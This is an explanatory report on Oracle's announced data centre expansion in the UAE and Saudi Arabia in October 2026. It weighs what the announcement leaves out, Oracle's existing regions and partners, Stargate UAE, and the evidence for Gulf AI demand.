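# Oracle's data centre expansion in the UAE and Saudi Arabia

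## What did Oracle announce in October 2026?

Oracle is an American technology company that sells database software, business applications and computing power that customers rent over the internet. On 29 October 2026, The National, an Abu Dhabi newspaper, reported that Oracle was opening more data centres in the United Arab Emirates (UAE) and Saudi Arabia. A data centre is a building full of computers, with the power and cooling they need. The report, Aarti Nagraj's *Oracle opening more data centres in UAE and Saudi Arabia* (2026), came out a day after Oracle's annual conference, Oracle AI World, ended in Las Vegas.

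The newspaper's headline attributed the expansion to soaring demand for AI. According to the summary, Oracle was also offering "digital embassies", which are data stores in a foreign country that remain, by agreement, under the law of the state that owns the data. The photo caption says Oracle is wary of making the new locations public after Iran targeted several data centres in the Gulf. The full text requires registration, but the headline, summary and caption are open to everyone. They do not name an Oracle executive or make clear whether "soars" was the company's description of demand or the newspaper's.

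This probably came from an interview or a press briefing, not a formal announcement. AI World ran from 25 to 28 October, the dates Oracle had published, and Nagraj was there. Three days before the data centre story, she published *Oracle launches new agentic AI to take on complex tasks* (2026), with her own photograph of Mike Sicilia, Oracle's co-chief executive, at the event. Oracle issued formal releases that week on other subjects, including its plan to offer Google's AI chips through its cloud (Oracle, 2026) and a collaboration with OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT (Oracle, 2026). In mid-November, Oracle's *AI Data Centers* page, where the company posts news of its building projects, still had nothing on the Gulf. This evidence is not proof, since the photograph shows that Nagraj attended the conference but not that she met her source for the Gulf story there.

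A formal release commits a company to much more than a remark to a reporter does, and gives outsiders more to check later. When Oracle opened a second Saudi location in August 2024, its release named the city, Riyadh, and described the opening as part of a $1.5 billion investment in the country (Oracle, 2024). Its release for the Dubai opening four years earlier named the city and several customers, including the ports company DP World (Oracle, 2020).

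### What is missing

The open parts of Nagraj's report do not give the number of sites, their size, their cost or their opening dates. They do not name a host partner, the local company that owns or runs the building where a cloud company installs its computers. They also do not specify whether Oracle is creating new cloud regions (the locations it offers to customers) or adding to existing ones. Oracle does not appear to have issued a release with these details, and no other outlet appears to have reported the story independently.

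Iran's attacks are a good reason to withhold a site's address but a weaker reason to withhold its size or timing, both of which other companies in the region disclosed that autumn. At a Saudi technology conference on 31 August, Microsoft told customers that they could use its new Saudi region from November, according to Asharq Al-Awsat's *Microsoft to Make Its Saudi Arabia Datacenter Region Available in November* (2026). *45MW AI data centre campus planned at Khazaen* (Prabhu, 2026) gave the capacity of a project in neighbouring Oman. Oracle is also more open about its sites in the United States. Its *AI Data Centers* page shows aerial photographs of construction sites in Texas, New Mexico, Wisconsin and Michigan, each with the name of the place.

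### What Oracle sells

Oracle made its name with databases, the software organisations use to keep their records, and is still well known for them (Kerner, 2026, *Oracle’s OCI expansion hints at where AI infrastructure is headed*). Its other main products are Oracle Cloud Infrastructure (OCI), the Fusion business applications, and NetSuite, a package for small and medium-sized companies, according to the Japanese trade site Cloud Watch's report on Oracle AI World and Suite World (2026).

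OCI is the product behind the Gulf expansion. Companies that use it rent a share of Oracle's computers over a network instead of buying and housing their own, and give them back when they no longer need them. Oracle started behind its rivals in this business. *Oracle to expand Dubai operations amid plans to build more cloud regions* (The National, 2024) cites world market shares from October 2023 of 32 per cent for Amazon, 22 for Microsoft, 11 for Google and 2 for Oracle. Those figures are three years old, so they reflect Oracle's starting position better than its current one.

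### Why "more data centres" can mean several things

A cloud region is one or more data centres in one area that a cloud company offers to customers as a single location. Customers choose which region holds their software and data. When Oracle opened its Dubai region, Sharma reported in *Oracle opens second-generation cloud facility in UAE* that it would have at least two data centres and would offer disaster recovery. Disaster recovery usually means keeping a second copy of a customer's system on separate machines, ready to take over if the first copy fails. A second copy in the next building is enough to protect against an electrical fault, but it needs to be farther away to protect against a war.

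A new data centre doesn't necessarily mean a new region. Oracle could add a building to a region it already sells, and customers would get more capacity under the same region name. It could also expand a region without a new building. In November 2025 the company announced a "major expansion" of its Abu Dhabi region. It was adding a cluster of more than 4,000 Nvidia AI chips, according to CXO Insight Middle East's *Oracle accelerates sovereign AI with first supercluster deployment in the Middle East* (2025).

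Some of the sites may also come from earlier plans. In January 2025 Oracle had 11 live regions in the Middle East and Africa, including Dubai, Abu Dhabi, Riyadh and Jeddah, and another 14 "coming online", according to The National's *Oracle boosts Abu Dhabi investment fivefold on AI and cloud demand* (2025). If the data centres announced in October 2026 are among those 14, Oracle is continuing its existing programme after the attacks rather than making a new commitment in response to new demand. The open parts of Nagraj's report are compatible with both possibilities.

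Oracle's secrecy about the locations perhaps makes additions to existing regions, or sites for a single customer, somewhat more likely than new public regions. Oracle has so far sold its public regions by city, and customers with legal duties about where their data is stored need to know at least the country. It would therefore be hard to sell a public region for long without disclosing roughly where it is, whereas Oracle could easily add a building to the Dubai or Riyadh region without disclosing the address. This is only an inference, and Oracle may have been holding back city names until opening day.

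### Whose building it is

Under the host partner model, a cloud company can open a data centre without building one. A local company provides the building, electricity connection, cooling and security guards. The cloud company installs its own computers, connects them to its network and sells the service. Oracle, for example, plans a cloud region in Nairobi and in January 2026 chose a local company, iXAfrica Data Centres, to host it, according to Telecompaper's *Oracle discusses Nairobi Region progress with Kenyan government*.

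A local company can also sell and run Oracle's cloud under its own name, through an arrangement called Oracle Alloy. In February 2026, Oracle (2026) announced that Ooredoo, a Qatari telecoms company, would use Alloy to offer more than 200 of Oracle's cloud and AI services from Ooredoo's data centres in Qatar.

Without the name of a host partner for the UAE and Saudi sites, an outsider cannot tell who pays for the buildings, who decides on their physical protection, or who bears the loss if a missile hits one. The omission also makes Oracle's sites harder to count. The regional total that The National gave in January 2025 included regions that individual customers operate directly as well as Oracle's public ones, so a site that Oracle describes as its own may be run by someone else.

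### Why AI needs special chips, and why size comes in megawatts

Much of the computing that AI customers want runs on GPUs, the chips developers use to train and run most AI models. A modern AI model consists largely of a long list of numbers. The computer produces each fragment of an answer by doing multiplication and addition with those numbers. Training repeats this over enormous quantities of text or images, adjusting the numbers slightly after each batch to reduce the model's errors.

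Most of these multiplications do not depend on one another, so a machine can do many of them at the same time. An ordinary processor has a modest number of powerful cores, which suit work that has to be done step by step. A GPU (graphics processing unit) has thousands of simple arithmetic units that work side by side. Engineers first designed these chips to work out the colours of millions of points on a screen at once. The largest models do not fit on one chip, so operators wire thousands of GPUs together. The chips constantly exchange results, and long cables slow them down, so operators want them close together, often in one building.

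That much hardware in one place needs a lot of electricity, nearly all of which turns into heat that the building must remove. Power and cooling therefore limit how much computing a data centre can hold, so the industry states size in megawatts (MW), a unit of power, or in gigawatts (GW, 1,000 MW) for the largest sites. Floor area is a poor guide because a cabinet of GPUs can draw many times the power of a cabinet of ordinary servers, and chip counts go out of date with each new generation.

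Oracle announced a cluster of about 4,000 GPUs for Abu Dhabi. If each GPU draws 2 kilowatts, including its share of server and cooling power, the cluster would need roughly 8 MW. At that rate, the 45 MW campus in Oman could power about 22,500 GPUs if it held nothing else.

Gulf data centre projects differ in size by a factor of more than a hundred. The Omani campus is smaller than a 100 MW data centre in Ajman. The Abu Dhabi company Khazna was building that centre in January 2025 as its biggest in the Emirates, according to The National. At the top of the range, state-backed companies in Abu Dhabi are working on an AI campus with a target of 5 GW, as the Saudi newspaper Al-Eqtisadiah reported in *Gulf data centre projects press ahead despite war risks* (2026, in Arabic). "More data centres" could mean projects of any size in that range. Without a figure in megawatts, nobody can tell whether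 Oracle's expansion is large or small, and a count of the buildings would not help much.

Power also affects timing, because a finished data centre can't run until its grid connection is ready. At a data centre conference in the UAE on 17 November, government and technology leaders argued that the pace of AI building in the country would depend on how closely planners coordinate power, security and system design from the start, according to TradeArabia's *UAE’s AI build-out 'depends on a united approach to power, security'* (2026). A signed power contract would be better evidence of when Oracle's new sites will open than an executive's estimate.

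### Why the computers have to be in the country

Data residency laws require organisations to store certain data inside the country, typically government files, bank records and medical records. A shop in Riyadh could host its website in Frankfurt and few of its customers would notice, but an organisation covered by these laws cannot keep such data in a foreign cloud region. A cloud company that wants its business therefore needs computers in the country. "I don't think there's a government in the world who isn't concerned" about data protection and residency, Mr Redshaw, an executive at Oracle, which sells services to meet these requirements, told The National in January 2025.

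The same logic applies to processing data for AI as to storing it. If a ministry wants to train a model on its own files and those files aren't allowed to leave the country, the GPUs have to be in the country too. Computer Weekly described Oracle's Abu Dhabi cluster as a way for governments and businesses to build large models without any data leaving the UAE.

Storing data inside a country does not determine who controls it, because a foreign company may still own and operate the machines. A sovereign cloud is a service designed to keep data, and often the operation of the cloud itself, under one country's law and control. Oracle has made sovereign cloud central to its Saudi business. At the end of August 2026, Asharq Al-Awsat (2026, in Arabic) reported that the company was betting on it there, along with AI agents, which are programs that carry out tasks with little supervision.

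Both governments want computing within their borders partly because they hope it will help their economies grow beyond oil and gas. Al-Eqtisadiah notes that they promote themselves to AI developers as reliable suppliers of land and abundant energy. They also want authority over the systems their ministries and companies increasingly depend on, and MEED's *Gulf stakes early claim to sovereign digital leadership* (2026) ranks the Gulf among the world's fastest-moving regions in securing that authority.

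## What does Oracle already run in the two countries?

Oracle has two public cloud regions in Saudi Arabia (Jeddah and Riyadh) and two in the UAE (Dubai and Abu Dhabi). The newest, Riyadh, opened in August 2024. Oracle does not appear to have opened another public region in either country between then and the October 2026 announcement, although it added AI chips in Abu Dhabi and signed up local companies to sell its cloud. It is also due to help operate Stargate UAE, a planned 1 GW AI computing site in Abu Dhabi that would be far larger than an ordinary cloud region.

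### The four public regions

Oracle opened its first region in the two countries in Jeddah in February 2020. Dubai followed in September 2020, with Etisalat, the UAE's biggest telecoms operator, as "telecom partner", though it is unclear whether that role included housing the computers. Oracle's founder, Larry Ellison, had said in September 2019 that he planned to have 36 of the company's second-generation regions worldwide by July 2021, including two in the UAE and two in Saudi Arabia, as Sharma reported when Dubai opened. Jeddah and Dubai met that deadline. Abu Dhabi opened four months late, in November 2021, according to the trade publication DCD. The second Saudi region opened three years late.

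Oracle announced the second Saudi region, in Riyadh, in February 2023. Later that year it chose center3, a Saudi data centre company that belongs to the telecoms group stc, as the host, and it opened the region on 6 August 2024. DCD's *Oracle launches second Saudi Arabian public cloud region* reports that Oracle's computers are in a center3 building. The eighteen months from announcement to opening are a rough guide to how long a new region takes when the city has been chosen and a local company can supply the building. Extending an existing site could be quicker.

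Computer Weekly's *Oracle deploys the Middle East’s first AI supercluster*, from late 2025, wrongly says Oracle was still planning to expand into Riyadh. Oracle had announced the opening there in its own release more than a year earlier. The article also dates the Abu Dhabi region to 2019, before Dubai. That may be a mix-up with an older type of Oracle facility, because Sharma described Dubai in 2020 as the company's first "second-generation" site in the UAE.

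A region's opening date is a poor guide to its size. In the Riyadh release, Oracle (2024) said it can open public regions faster by "starting with an optimal footprint and scaling as needed", meaning it opens them small and adds machines later. A region that opened in 2020 may therefore have grown many times over or hardly at all.

Oracle's customers in the two countries include banks, ports, a railway and a customs authority. Much of what they run is probably ordinary business computing, such as databases and accounts, rather than AI. But Oracle now promotes its cloud for AI. At LEAP, a technology conference in Riyadh that began on 31 August 2026, it presented Jeddah and Riyadh as places where organisations could build and run AI models without their data leaving Saudi Arabia, according to the technology site tbreak (2026). Oracle cited stc, the mining company Ma'aden and the telecoms company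 Zain as customers moving work onto its cloud.

### The region at NEOM

Since 2021, Oracle has been promising another Saudi region, this one at NEOM, the planned $500 billion high-tech city. In October of that year, NEOM's technology subsidiary announced Oracle as the first tenant of its future data centre, according to CXO Insight Middle East's *Oracle Announces Second Cloud Region in Saudi Arabia with Neom Tech* (2021). Arab News' *Oracle signed as first tenant of NEOM’s data centre* reports that the subsidiary also announced a $500 million joint venture with EzdiTek to build and operate the data centre. Oracle would therefore rent space in a building that other companies had yet to finish.

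In May 2023 Oracle's chief information officer said that the Neom region would go live "soon" (Cabral, 2023, *Oracle's cloud region in Neom to be online 'soon'*). Oracle still called it "planned" in August 2024, and in January 2025 The National noted that the company had repeated "soon" during the previous year. At LEAP in 2026, five years after the first announcement, the Saudi regions on offer were Jeddah and Riyadh.

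Oracle's numbering of its Saudi regions also suggests a delay. In February 2023 it called Riyadh its "third" public region in the country, apparently counting NEOM as the second, but when Riyadh opened, Oracle called it the second.

Oracle has almost certainly not opened its public region at NEOM, but it does not appear to have cancelled it. A smaller arrangement could still be running there. In July 2022, NEOM's technology subsidiary chose an Oracle "dedicated region", according to CXO Insight Middle East's *NEOM Tech & Digital Selects Oracle for Major Cloud Infrastructure Project* (2022). A dedicated region serves one organisation, so it might never appear on public lists of cloud regions.

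### Who owns the building, and who signs the contract

Oracle uses the word "region" for three arrangements that differ a good deal in who does what.

| | Public region | Dedicated region | Alloy region |
|---|---|---|---|
| Building | Often a host partner's | The customer's own | One that the local seller owns or rents |
| Machines | Oracle installs and runs them | Oracle normally supplies and maintains them | The local seller runs the service, with Oracle's support and updates |
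| Customer's contract | With Oracle | With Oracle, for one organisation | With the local seller |
| Example | Riyadh, in a center3 building | Oman's government, in Muscat and Ibri | OneCloud, from e& enterprise in the UAE |

A small company that wants to rent a few servers would normally use a public region, while a dedicated region is for a large organisation that wants a whole Oracle cloud to itself. The machines sit in the customer's data centre, so the customer controls physical access to them but relies on Oracle to keep them working. w.media's *Oracle announces second OCI region in Oman* reports that the two dedicated regions in Oman offer more than 200 Oracle services to government bodies there.

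With Alloy, customers buy Oracle's cloud from another company. As of October 2025, e& enterprise planned to offer an Alloy service called OneCloud from early 2026 to government bodies, regulated industries and other companies in the UAE (Oracle, 2025). Its parent group, e& (formerly Etisalat), was Oracle's telecom partner in Dubai and now also sells Oracle's cloud under its own brand. e& enterprise staff advise and support customers around the clock, while Oracle supports the underlying region and adds new features as they reach its public regions. A ministry with a OneCloud fault would therefore call e& enterprise, which might need Oracle to fix it.

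Oracle's deal with du, another Emirati telecoms company, is hard to categorise. The two companies agreed in January 2024 to develop a sovereign cloud and added AI services for government that June. Sharma's *Oracle plans to enhance cyber security measures in the Middle East* lists du among the partners building dedicated regions for government bodies, together with stc and Injazat, a technology business within the Abu Dhabi AI company G42. But du resells the service to the governments of Dubai and the northern emirates, so to customers the arrangement looks much more like Alloy.

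This makes Oracle's totals hard to use. On the day Riyadh opened, Oracle counted eight regions in the Middle East and North Africa, while DCD called Riyadh the company's fifth in the Middle East. The most likely explanation is that Oracle included sites that outsiders cannot rent, though North Africa may account for part of the gap. Some of Oracle's figures also include planned sites. For example, it has counted more than 60 "live or planned" dedicated and Alloy regions worldwide, a total that can rise without any new region opening.

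### Pledges and openings

Oracle has made three large investment pledges for the two countries. The first, in February 2023, was $1.5 billion for Saudi Arabia, to open a site in Riyadh and enlarge the one in Jeddah. The pledge was part of a memorandum of understanding, which usually records what the parties intend without obliging them to spend. The Riyadh site has opened, but it is unclear how much of the $1.5 billion Oracle has spent. In September 2024, Richard Smith, who runs Oracle's technology business in Europe, the Middle East and Africa, gave Sharma no figure for the company's investment in the region.

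The second pledge came in January 2025, when Nick Redshaw, Oracle's head in the UAE, promised "a 5X investment in the Abu Dhabi region". He didn't disclose the sum or say what it was five times of, which could be everything Oracle had spent there since 2021 or only the previous year's budget. Nobody outside the company can therefore check whether Oracle kept this promise.

The third and largest was $14 billion over ten years for cloud and AI infrastructure in Saudi Arabia. Oracle announced it in May 2025, during President Donald Trump's visit to the Gulf, according to Middle East AI News' *Oracle deploys its first Middle East supercluster in Abu Dhabi*. This is a weaker source than Oracle's own releases. The newsletter discloses that AI helped to write and edit the article, and the article wrongly lists Riyadh as a future region. If the figure is right and Oracle spreads the money evenly,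 it would spend $1.4 billion a year, nearly as much as it had promised in total in 2023, and would have spent about $2 billion by October 2026. The new Saudi data centres may well be part of this programme rather than additional investment.

In September 2024 Smith told Sharma that Oracle aimed to have 20 fully deployed regions in the Middle East and Africa by 2025, each with at least two data centres. Four months later it had 11, with another 14 on the way. To reach 20 in 2025, Oracle would have had to open nine regions in a year, after taking about five years to open the first 11.

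Oracle does not appear to have published a later count for the region, so it is unclear whether it reached its target of 20. At least one obvious candidate, the Nairobi region, was late, as Oracle chose a host for it only in January 2026. The target also covered countries on two continents and may have included single-customer sites, so Oracle could have met it without opening anything new to the public in the UAE or Saudi Arabia.

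Oracle has kept its specific promises better than its general ones. For the Riyadh region, it named the city at the start and a host within months, and the region opened a year and a half after the announcement. NEOM also had a named location and host, but the host still had to create the data centre. The open parts of Nagraj's report include neither a city nor a host for the newly announced expansion, which makes it more like the 20-region target than the Riyadh plan, and much harder to hold Oracle to.

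### The supercluster in Abu Dhabi

The most concrete addition since Riyadh is the cluster of more than 4,000 Nvidia GPUs in Abu Dhabi, which Oracle announced ten months after the fivefold pledge. Oracle calls it a "supercluster", meaning that the chips are connected closely enough for a customer to use thousands of them on one job. It was Oracle's first supercluster in the Middle East with Blackwell chips, which Nvidia introduced in 2024.

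Customers can use the cluster to train models and for inference, which means running finished models. Oracle aimed it at governments and regulated industries such as banking, energy and health care. Previously, a Gulf customer that wanted this many modern chips from Oracle would probably have had to rent them in Europe or North America. The cluster is also meant to help Abu Dhabi's government reach its goal of becoming "AI-native", a vague term, by 2027.

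Oracle designed the system to grow to 131,072 GPUs, so the Abu Dhabi installation is about 3 per cent of that. Middle East AI News also repeated the claim that Blackwell chips can run large language models up to 30 times faster than the previous generation, on a twenty-fifth of the energy. Those are best-case figures, and the gains should be smaller on most work.

### Stargate UAE

Oracle is one of several partners in Stargate UAE, an AI computing site that is to have 1 GW of capacity and cost $30 billion. The partners announced it in May 2025, the week after the presidential tour that brought the Saudi pledge. The site is the first phase of a planned 5 GW "UAE-US AI Campus", which the U.S. Department of Commerce's *UAE and US Presidents attend the unveiling of Phase 1* (2025) described as the largest such deployment outside the United States.

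G42 leads the project. Sheikh Tahnoun bin Zayed, the UAE's national security adviser and the president's brother, controls the company. Its subsidiary Khazna Data Centres is building the site, and OpenAI and Oracle are to operate the computers, according to Mohamed bin Zayed's *Global tech alliance launches Stargate UAE* (2025), an announcement on the UAE president's website. Nvidia supplies its Grace Blackwell GB300 systems, and Cisco provides security and network equipment. The Japanese investment group SoftBank is also a partner, as it is in the original US Stargate venture with OpenAI and Oracle. G42 plans to power the campus with nuclear, solar and natural gas, according to EconoTimes' *G42 Chief Says UAE Aims to Export AI Services* (2026).

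The division of labour resembles the host partner model, but the customers are different. In Riyadh, thousands of organisations could each rent a small share of the machines from Oracle. At its American Stargate sites, Oracle supplies computing in bulk to OpenAI, and the Abu Dhabi site will probably work similarly. People in the UAE would then mostly use the site through AI services, without renting its chips themselves. Ellison has said that the finished site could connect every government agency and commercial institution in the country to the most advanced AI models, according to The Straits Times' *UAE revises AI data center plan after Iranian attacks, sources say* (2026).

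The first 200 MW would probably hold 100,000 Nvidia chips, according to The New Arab's *'Stargate UAE' AI datacenter to begin operation in 2026*. That is about 25 times as many as in Oracle's Abu Dhabi supercluster. At the same number of chips per megawatt, the full gigawatt would hold about half a million.

The remaining 4 GW of the campus may not involve Oracle. In October 2025 G42 was in advanced talks with other American companies, including Google and Microsoft, according to Semafor's *Massive Stargate UAE data center takes shape* (2025). The UAE has since begun to revise the plan for the campus because of the war, and may spread it over several sites. But two people briefed on the matter told Reuters they expected the first phase to go ahead with some added protection.

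OpenAI's commitment is harder to judge. Al-Eqtisadiah reported in September 2026 that OpenAI had cut back its plans for other Stargate sites outside the United States and dropped the brand from newer projects. The first phase of the campus reportedly no longer uses the Stargate name either. OpenAI said it was still making good progress on infrastructure in the UAE, and the name change does not mean that construction has been cancelled. But if OpenAI took less of the capacity than it had planned, Oracle and G42 would need to find other users for a very large number of chips.

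### Is the first 200 MW running?

By early December 2026, there was no public sign that the first 200 MW had gone live. The partners had promised at the launch that it would do so by the end of the year.

By December 2025, workers had poured more than 100,000 cubic metres of concrete for the first phase of Stargate UAE, and G42 expected to complete it in the third quarter of 2026, according to Kamel (2025), in *Stargate UAE's first phase to be completed in third quarter of 2026*. In June 2026, TradeArabia's *Largest AI campus outside of US to open in Abu Dhabi* (2026) reported that it was expected to be operating "before the end of this year". By September, Khazna was aiming for the fourth quarter and described itself as "on track", according to The Washington Post's *Middle East’s data centre push endures under the cloud of war*.

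This looks like a delay of about three months, which would be modest for a project of this size in a country under missile attack, particularly after Iran's armed forces named the site as a possible target in April. But it might not be a delay, because the earlier date was for completing construction and the later one was for delivering or operating the capacity. Builders often finish the shell of a data centre before the operator has installed and tested its computers.

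EconoTimes found on 26 October that G42 had still given no date more exact than 2026. On 17 November, a company press release published by IT Business Net as *Abu Dhabi’s 1 GW AI Campus Needs More Power* (2026) described the first 200 MW as "supposed to be live this year", which suggests that it was not live then. A site this prominent would normally open with a ceremony and publicity, so the lack of any reported opening is fairly strong evidence that regular service had not begun, though some of the chips could have been running in tests.

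Even if the first phase opens in December, most of the work will remain. In October 2025, G42 expected to finish the whole gigawatt in five phases within three years, according to The National's *Stargate UAE progress* (2025). The first phase has taken about a year and a half since the launch. To meet the autumn 2028 target, Khazna would have to complete the other four phases, 800 MW in all, in less than two years, which would mean building several at once.

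## How strong is the evidence that AI demand is soaring?

The evidence is strong for Oracle's business as a whole but much weaker for the UAE and Saudi Arabia. Oracle does not appear to publish sales, contract or usage figures for the Gulf, and the freely available parts of Nagraj's report give no figure for demand either.

"Demand" can mean at least four things here. The first is signed contracts, which Oracle's backlog measures. The second is how many of Oracle's existing GPUs are in use and what customers pay to keep them. The third is the uptake of AI by people and offices, which Microsoft estimates by country. The fourth is planned data centres, for which there is a regional count of 174 projects. Planned construction is the weakest evidence, since it shows only what builders expect customers to want.

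### Oracle's signed contracts

Oracle (2026) reported a backlog of $664 billion at the end of August 2026. Backlog, listed in Oracle's accounts as "remaining performance obligations", means signed sales that a company has not yet delivered or counted as revenue. Oracle's backlog was $455 billion a year earlier, according to CRN's *Oracle Q1 Earnings*.

Much of the revenue in Oracle's backlog is years away. Hilary Maxson, Oracle's finance chief, expects about half of the backlog to become revenue within 36 months, according to Wallstreetcn's account (in Chinese) of the company's September earnings call. That would average about $110 billion a year, more than the roughly $90 billion Oracle expects from its whole business in the current financial year. The quarter's new AI contracts, worth more than $30 billion, will bring in no revenue before the financial year that starts in June 2027.

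A signed contract is better evidence of demand than a forecast, but only if the customer can pay. Oracle's September release does not break down the backlog by customer. The Wall Street Journal reported in September 2025 that OpenAI had agreed to buy about $300 billion of computing from Oracle over roughly five years. If that contract is unchanged, OpenAI alone accounts for about 45 per cent of the backlog. Oracle named Meta and Nvidia among the customers behind a further rise in December 2025, so a few American AI companies probably account for well over half. OpenAI also has many other bills to pay. By November 2025 its chief executive, Sam Altman, put its data centre commitments at $1.4 trillion (Alexander, 2026, *Gulf States Retain Advantages in the AI Race Despite War*).

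Some of the backlog may be for Stargate UAE, but that part would mostly reflect OpenAI's needs and would be weak evidence of demand from banks in Dubai or ministries in Riyadh.

### Are the existing machines full?

Oracle delivered more than 300,000 GPUs and 850 MW of data centre capacity to its AI customers between the end of May and its results on 10 September. The Abu Dhabi supercluster has about 4,000 GPUs, little more than 1 per cent of that number. A single campus in Abilene, Texas, received 131,000 of the chips, according to *Oracle Turns Up The AI Heat With Cloud Infrastructure Boom, Agentic Apps* (Kovar, 2026). OpenAI trained its GPT-6 Astra model there.

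Alexander cites an industry association's count of about 1 GW of data centre capacity built or under construction in the six Gulf Cooperation Council (GCC) states at the end of 2024. The UAE and Saudi Arabia had about 40 per cent each, and most of the region's capacity was for ordinary cloud computing. Oracle therefore added almost as much capacity worldwide in about three months as the region had built or begun by the end of 2024.

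Oracle says in its release that demand for AI computing "continues to grow faster than supply". Oracle benefits if investors believe this, but Clay Magouyrk, its other co-chief executive, gave two figures on the September call that support it. GPU utilisation was 97.9 per cent, and customers renewed or took over expiring GPU capacity at prices 20 per cent above the old contracts.

Utilisation can mean the share of chips that customers have rented or the share that are busy at a given moment. Magouyrk probably meant rented chips, because it is hard to keep nearly every chip in a large fleet busy all the time. If so, when a customer rents 1,000 GPUs and leaves half idle, all 1,000 still count as used.

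The price rise is more persuasive. Most of the GPUs that came up for renewal were at least four years old, and chips normally lose value as faster ones appear. Customers who pay more for old chips probably can't get enough new ones. But Oracle had far fewer GPUs four years ago than it has now, so the price rise may apply to only a small share of them.

Both figures are also worldwide. A utilisation rate or rental price for Dubai or Riyadh would be much better evidence of demand in the Gulf than the $664 billion backlog.

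### How many people use AI there?

Microsoft estimates that the UAE has the highest rate of AI use in the world. In the second quarter of 2026, 73.3 per cent of its working-age population used generative AI, according to Al Bayan's *UAE leads the world in generative AI use* (2026, in Arabic). Singapore was next at 64.3 per cent and the world average was 18.8 per cent, according to RYT9's report on the Microsoft figures (2026, in Thai).

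Saudi Arabia is well behind the UAE in AI adoption but is climbing. Its adoption rate was 26.2 per cent in the second half of 2025, according to Middle East AI News' *UAE extends global lead in AI adoption*. In the second quarter of 2026 it rose from 30th to 25th place, the biggest jump of any country. Microsoft's *Global AI Diffusion Q1 2026 Trends and Insights* (2026) reported 26 economies above 30 per cent, so Saudi Arabia, in 25th place a quarter later, was probably at 30 per cent or slightly more.

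These estimates are based on data from Microsoft's own products, adjusted for differences between countries such as the market shares of operating systems and devices (Microsoft, 2026). The adjustments could be wrong, especially where many people use AI only on phones. The UAE's lead over the world average is too large for such errors to explain, but they could account for a difference of two or three percentage points between countries.

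The larger problem is that the survey counts users, but demand for data centres depends on how much computing those users need. Someone who asks a chatbot one question in three months counts the same as a programmer who runs AI agents all day, although the programmer may need thousands of times as much computing. The figures also don't show where the computing happens. A question typed in Dubai may go to a data centre in Europe, and no law forbids this for most private users.

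The number of people in the UAE who have yet to adopt AI is also shrinking. The adoption rate rose from 64 per cent in late 2025 to 70.1 per cent in the first quarter of 2026, then by only about three more points in the second. Much of the further growth in demand for computing there will have to come from heavier use by existing users. Heavier use is quite likely, because AI agents use far more computing than chatbots do, but the adoption figures do not measure it.

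### What are governments and companies buying?

Governments are probably the most dependable local customers, because their data often has to stay in the country. In January 2025, Abu Dhabi announced that it would spend 13 billion dirhams (about $3.5 billion) over three years to become an "AI-native" government by 2027. That budget also has to cover software, training and staff. Alexander puts the cost of 1 GW of AI capacity at $10 billion to $20 billion or more, so even the entire budget would buy at most about 350 MW. The programme is a good reason to enlarge a cloud region, but it could not fill a campus of several gigawatts.

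In Saudi Arabia the main buyer is HUMAIN, an AI company that the kingdom's sovereign wealth fund launched in May 2025. HUMAIN took over ALLaM, an Arabic language model, from the national AI authority and later merged with the AI arm of Aramco, the state oil company. At the end of August 2026 it signed an agreement with the Saudi communications ministry to strengthen the country's AI infrastructure, according to Asharq Al-Awsat. It also agreed to use Microsoft's services, and Microsoft is to offer ALLaM on its platforms, according to Al-Eqtisadiah.

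HUMAIN's purchases are ambiguous evidence of demand, though. It buys chips and buildings in order to sell computing to others, so a large order shows only that the Saudi state expects customers. The same is true of the telecoms companies that resell Oracle's cloud. After e& enterprise signed up for Oracle Alloy, it still had to find ministries and banks to use the machines.

Saudi companies are adopting some AI and cloud services. A Microsoft executive told Al-Eqtisadiah that the sectors doing so included tourism, education, aviation, logistics and energy. Microsoft had also taught basic AI skills to about 1.6 million people there since April. The Saudi customers that Oracle named at LEAP, such as stc and Ma'aden, are large enough to buy a great deal of computing, but Oracle does not appear to have published the size of their contracts or how much of the work is AI. The share matters because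 ordinary cloud work, such as running a mining company's accounts, adds almost nothing to a shortage of GPUs.

### The $93 billion of projects

The Gulf has more than 174 active data centre projects worth over $93 billion, according to TradeArabia's *GCC data centre investment surpasses $93bn* (2026). The average is about $530 million per project, but a few very large projects probably make up much of the total. If the total includes Stargate UAE at its reported cost of $30 billion, that site alone accounts for nearly a third of it.

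It is unclear how far along a project has to be to count as "active". In construction databases the word often covers everything from early designs to half-finished buildings, and many early designs are never built.

Ten months earlier, Analysys Mason's *Accelerated investment in AI data centres in the GCC region* (2025) gave a more cautious estimate. It found just over $30 billion of announced investment up to 2030 and forecast that $5–7 billion of it would come in 2026. At $6 billion a year, $93 billion would take more than 15 years to spend. Analysys Mason, a consultancy, has worked for HUMAIN and center3, so it has no obvious reason to understate the market.

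The gap between $30 billion and $93 billion partly reflects different counting methods, so it does not show that investment tripled in ten months. Analysys Mason counted only AI data centres, and it priced Stargate UAE at $8–10 billion instead of $30 billion, probably because it left out most of the chips. The lower Stargate price alone accounts for at least $20 billion of the gap.

In late November, TradeArabia's *GCC's $93bn AI build-out to be 'decided by deployment not capital'* (2026) reported the view that the projects are now limited by the region's ability to power, house and operate the equipment, rather than by money. The argument seems to come from Submer, which sells cooling systems for data centres and so has a commercial interest in it. If it is right, many of the 174 projects will open late, and a glut in the next year or two becomes less likely.

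### What are Oracle's rivals doing?

Microsoft intends to spend over $10 billion in Kuwait, Qatar, Saudi Arabia and the UAE by 2030, according to Arab News' *Microsoft plans to invest over $10bn in the Gulf* (2026). TradeArabia's *Microsoft commits over $10bn to Middle East AI, cloud expansion* (2026) reports that the sum includes running costs as well as buildings and equipment. Some of the money will go on undersea and overland cables that provide backup connections.

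Most of the $10 billion Microsoft announced in September may not be new. The company had already announced $7.9 billion for the UAE for 2026 to 2029, according to Analysys Mason. If the $10 billion includes that sum, the September announcement added little more than $2 billion, spread over four countries. Microsoft was also already spending at a similar pace. In *Microsoft's $15.2 billion USD investment in the UAE*, from November 2025, it put its spending there from 2023 to the end of 2025 at just over $7.3 billion, or about $2.4 billion a year, including a $1.5 billion stake in G42.

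Warner (2026), in *Microsoft doubles down on investment in the Gulf*, calls the plan "a drop in the bucket" of global AI spending but also a vote of confidence in the Gulf when the Iran war had raised doubts about the region's technology plans. Both descriptions seem fair. Spread evenly, the plan comes to less than $2.5 billion a year, while Alexander reports that Alphabet, Microsoft, Amazon and Meta together planned to spend $650 billion in 2026.

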